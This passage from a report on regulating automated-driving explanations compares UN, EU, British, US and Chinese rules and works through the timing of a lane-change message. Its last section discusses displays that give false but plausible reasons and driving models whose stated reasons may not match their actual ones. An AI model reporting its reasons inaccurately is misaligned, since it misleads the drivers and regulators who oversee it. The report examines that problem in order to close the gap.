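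When the car proposes a lane change or turn for the driver to confirm, it must have a "justifiable reason", and it must not proceed if that reason no longer applies when the driver confirms. The car only has to show the driver the proposed manoeuvre. If it proposes a lane change because of a slow lorry, and the lorry leaves the motorway before the driver confirms, the car must cancel the lane change, but the driver may never learn that the lorry was involved.

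A car that starts a manoeuvre without asking the driver should notify them at least 3 seconds ahead "where possible". That qualification matters because a gap in traffic may open and close within 3 seconds.

The regulation treats over-trust as a safety risk. Its introduction warns that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, and may come to mistake it for full automation. The main safeguard is a camera that checks where the driver is looking. At speeds above 10 km/h, the latest permitted times are:

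| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take full control |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop |

At 110 km/h, a car covers 153 metres in 5 seconds and 550 metres in 18 seconds. The system may act sooner, and the manufacturer must also deal with drivers who repeatedly glance away.

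This check does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as places a driver needs to look. The timer therefore treats reading an explanation there as looking away from the driving task, even if the explanation is about the driving. A manufacturer could put the text on the windscreen instead, but a camera might then be unable to tell reading from watching the road, much as Ford's camera failed when a phone was held up in front of the driver.

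The manufacturer must also list and explain all of the system's messages in the documents it gives the approval authority. This is simple for a fixed set of labels like CW-Net's, but a language model can produce more sentences than anyone could list. The manufacturer would have to restrict the model to approved phrases or persuade the authority to accept a description of what it can produce. An approved list would make the wording predictable, though the car could still choose the wrong phrase.

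UNECE has kept changing the rules for driver assistance. The original text left gaps for hands-off driving and for some manoeuvres that the system starts itself. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed new standards that permit features the regulation had restricted. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, criticises the change for allowing risky "Level 2++" technology. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks regulatory documents, lists further proposals from April 2026 on detecting inattentive drivers and on manoeuvres started by the system. As cars start more manoeuvres themselves, supervising drivers will have more to anticipate, so the notice period will matter more than it did in 2024.

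### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, governments voted for the first global rules on systems that do all the driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they voted twice on the same rules on June 24, because two international agreements govern vehicle regulations. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for this, and each country has to write the rules into its own law.

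The version under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice gives governments six months from July 30, 2026 to object, which puts adoption at the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) gave an earlier date, reporting that it would take effect in about a month. To block it, more than a fifth of the parties would have to object, or at least 13 of the 62 that The Korea Herald counts. That many objections are unlikely after a unanimous vote.

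The new rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use, according to the drafting group's co-chair, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A manufacturer could use explanations as evidence in that safety case, as the engineering standards allow, without showing them to the people in the car.

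The rules also cover the safety of interactions between the system and its users, according to a notice on the draft in the US Federal Register. More rules may follow, because the working party behind them wants the drafting group to continue for another three years, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

After a collision, the draft would require the car to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move, according to comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States. This rule would have helped more in the Cruise crash than any message. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places.

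### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for transparency, human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy in high-risk AI, but these do not apply directly to carmakers. The Act exempts vehicles from most of its provisions and instead amends the laws on vehicle approval, so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components.

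The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and a future version could require that users be able to interpret what the system tells them. The Commission made the regulation under the EU's general vehicle safety law, which the AI Act amends. The instruction to "take into account" such requirements is weak, though, and the Commission could decide that a status light is enough. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to a list of uses such as recruitment and credit, and does not cover a car's decision to brake.

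A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay changes little in practice for cars, because the duties won't affect what cars must tell people until the Commission writes them into vehicle rules.

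Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme for cars that can drive without anyone monitoring them. Ministers must publish safety principles for judging whether a car is safe enough. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that automated cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. A car could satisfy both aims without explaining anything, because they concern how it drives. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

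The Act does give takeover requests legal force. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car demands that the person take control within a set period, the immunity ends when that period does, and the person is responsible again. A court would therefore need to know when the demand came and whether the person could perceive it. The reason for the demand makes no difference to who is responsible, though knowing it might help the person drive safely in the first few seconds after taking over.

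### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which requires a car to explain its driving. Companies must report to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, certain crashes involving Level 2 or automated driving systems. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles in January 2025. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case for regulators, and the Stay in Your Lane Act would require them to define where their systems can operate safely.

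The 2026 UN vote does not change American law by itself. According to the Federal Register notice on the draft, each country would start its own process to adopt some or all of it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global rules but doubts that many of them would work as American standards, which must be objective and measurable. It criticises the requirement to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" because nobody has defined how to measure that. The same objection would apply to a rule that explanations be "clear" or "meaningful". A rule might have a better chance if it specified how often drivers must correctly predict the car's next move after a one-second look at the display.

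NHTSA's 2013 federal guidelines on driver distraction from built-in screens recommend that a driver be able to complete a task with glances of no more than 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total. In one recommended test, 24 people try the task in a driving simulator. For the task to pass, at least 21 of them must average 2 seconds or less per glance, spend 12 seconds or less glancing in total, and have no more than 15% of their glances last over 2 seconds.

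These limits are voluntary and were designed for tasks such as entering an address. NHTSA excluded activities that are part of operating the car safely, and a manufacturer could argue that reading why the car is braking is one. The limits also apply to each task separately. If a car explained one manoeuvre a minute and each explanation took a 2-second glance, every explanation could meet the limits even though the driver would spend two minutes of every hour reading.

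In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a more prescriptive draft standard for Level 2 driver assistance, which would be mandatory, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027. It would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze and to respond when the driver stops supervising. Like Regulation 171, these requirements would protect against inattention whether or not the driver understands the car's decisions.

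Chinese rules could affect many drivers, since more than 60% of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance, according to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. A separate mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems had reached the approval stage by June 2026. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that this standard will strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. Many drivers don't know what their car cannot detect, and training could teach them this before a drive, when it wouldn't take their eyes off the road.

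### What the car must record

Regulation 157 sometimes entitles investigators to a reason that the car does not have to give the driver. The car must log events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, each with a date and time. For a takeover request, it must also log the type of cause, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. These categories are coarse, so "unplanned event" could mean roadworks, heavy rain or a missing lane marking.

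The log also covers lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) describes a clarification that one log entry marks a lane-change manoeuvre the car abandoned. The car does not have to store what was on the screen at the time.

| Rules | What the person must receive at the time | What investigators or regulators can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 | Status, failures, takeover requests and lane changes | Timed log of events, with the type of cause for takeover requests |
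| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 (original text) | Status, limits, failures, speed limit and intended manoeuvres | The manufacturer's monitoring of serious crashes |
| UN rules on automated driving | Information suited to the user's role | Safety-relevant data, a safety case and reports from use |
| US federal rules | No specific message about the car's decisions | Reports of certain crashes |

Regulation 171 defines a serious crash as one in which someone needs medical help or an airbag or similar protection deploys while the system is switched on. New cars in the EU carry a crash recorder, which stores the last few seconds of data such as speed and braking. China has had a mandatory standard for data recorders in automated cars since January 2026. These records help investigators work out what the car did.

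Under the new UN rules, investigators should at least be able to retrieve the data easily. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs would make the records available through a connection that follows a public standard. In cars that a person can also drive, the screen would show when the automation was switched on and off. A driver could use this to check whether the person or the automation was driving at a given moment, but not to find out why the car swerved.

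If a driver claims after a crash that the display read "Road clear", investigators may have no way to check, because the rules in the table do not require the car to store the message. Storing messages would take little space. Ten messages a minute at 100 bytes each come to 60 kilobytes an hour, less than a single photograph.

### A sentence two seconds before a lane change

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway and decides to overtake. Two seconds before its wheel crosses the lane marking, the dashboard displays "Moving left to pass slow lorry". With the reading and reaction times assumed earlier, events unfold like this:

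| Time from crossing the line | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds before | The indicator starts, and the driver should already have received notice |
| 2 seconds before | The sentence appears |
| 0 | The driver finishes reading as the wheel crosses the line |
| 1 second after | The driver has looked up and found the relevant traffic |
| 2 seconds after | The driver decides to intervene |
| 2.5 seconds after | The driver's foot reaches the brake |

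By then, the car has travelled 76 metres since crossing the line. If a motorcycle was in the next lane, the explanation has come too late to help the driver avoid it.

If the sentence is the only notice, showing it 2 seconds before the manoeuvre also fails to meet the 3-second notice period in Regulation 171, unless earlier notice was impossible. The manufacturer could comply by showing an arrow at 3 seconds and adding the sentence at 2, but the driver might then be reading when a look in the mirror would be most useful.

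Showing the sentence 3 seconds before the wheel crosses the line would not be enough either. A driver who reads it needs 4.5 seconds to reach the brake, which is 1.5 seconds too late. A driver who only notices an arrow needs 2.5 seconds, which leaves half a second to spare. The legal notice period therefore suits a symbol better than a sentence. To give a reason in words, the car would have to decide on the lane change earlier than the rule provides for.

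The other rules are easier to satisfy:

| Rule | How the sentence fares |
|---|---|
| Regulation 171, gaze monitoring | Passes, since a 2-second look at the dashboard is well below the 5-second limit |
| Regulation 157, if the car were Level 3 | Passes as a visual signal, since the rule sets no notice period for the driver |
| NHTSA's distraction guidelines, if they apply | Borderline for a single glance, and far below the 12-second total |
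| Regulation 157, data recording | The car logs the lane change but need not log the sentence |

Whether the message meets the distraction guidelines depends on the reader. If it takes 2 seconds to read on average, many people will take longer, and because each message gets only one glance, they have no shorter glances to bring their average down. "Passing lorry" would be safer on this measure and lose little information.

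Every result in the table would stay the same if the sentence were false and the car were moving left because its software had mistaken a shadow for debris. The driver would see nothing wrong, because there is a slow lorry ahead.

### Where the rules are silent on accuracy

Regulation 171 requires messages to be "unambiguous, timely" and not to cause confusion. A false but plausible reason can meet all three conditions. The regulation is much more exact about things engineers can measure easily. A driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, and must look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again. The regulation doesn't specify how often messages must be true, or include a test of whether a stated reason produced the manoeuvre.

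Some general provisions could still apply to the worst cases. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have strategies against over-reliance and to design signals about proposed manoeuvres so as to avoid it. An approval authority could use these provisions to reject the message "Road clear, keeping lane" if it made drivers stop watching the road. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, and a display that regularly misled drivers might qualify. But authorities would have to show that the message affected safety, usually without a record of it.

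Other honesty rules cover what companies tell customers and the government. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from using manuals, videos and websites to mislead customers about a system's capabilities. Britain's Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, and a separate offence to give the government false safety information. None of these rules prohibits a car's display from giving the wrong reason for a lane change.

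A law requiring accurate messages would have to specify whether they must match the road or the software. If they had to match the road, the label "Approaching stopped vehicle" would have been forbidden in the traffic-cone incident, although it correctly showed what the planner was responding to. A rule that they match the software would allow "Road clear" when the software has missed a motorcycle. For a supervising driver, it would probably be more useful to require the software's actual reasons and ban general reassurance. Authorities could check whether the stated reasons are the actual ones with the editing tests that researchers already run on driving models. They would still have to set a pass mark, and the results for Alpamayo suggest that some current models would fail a strict one.
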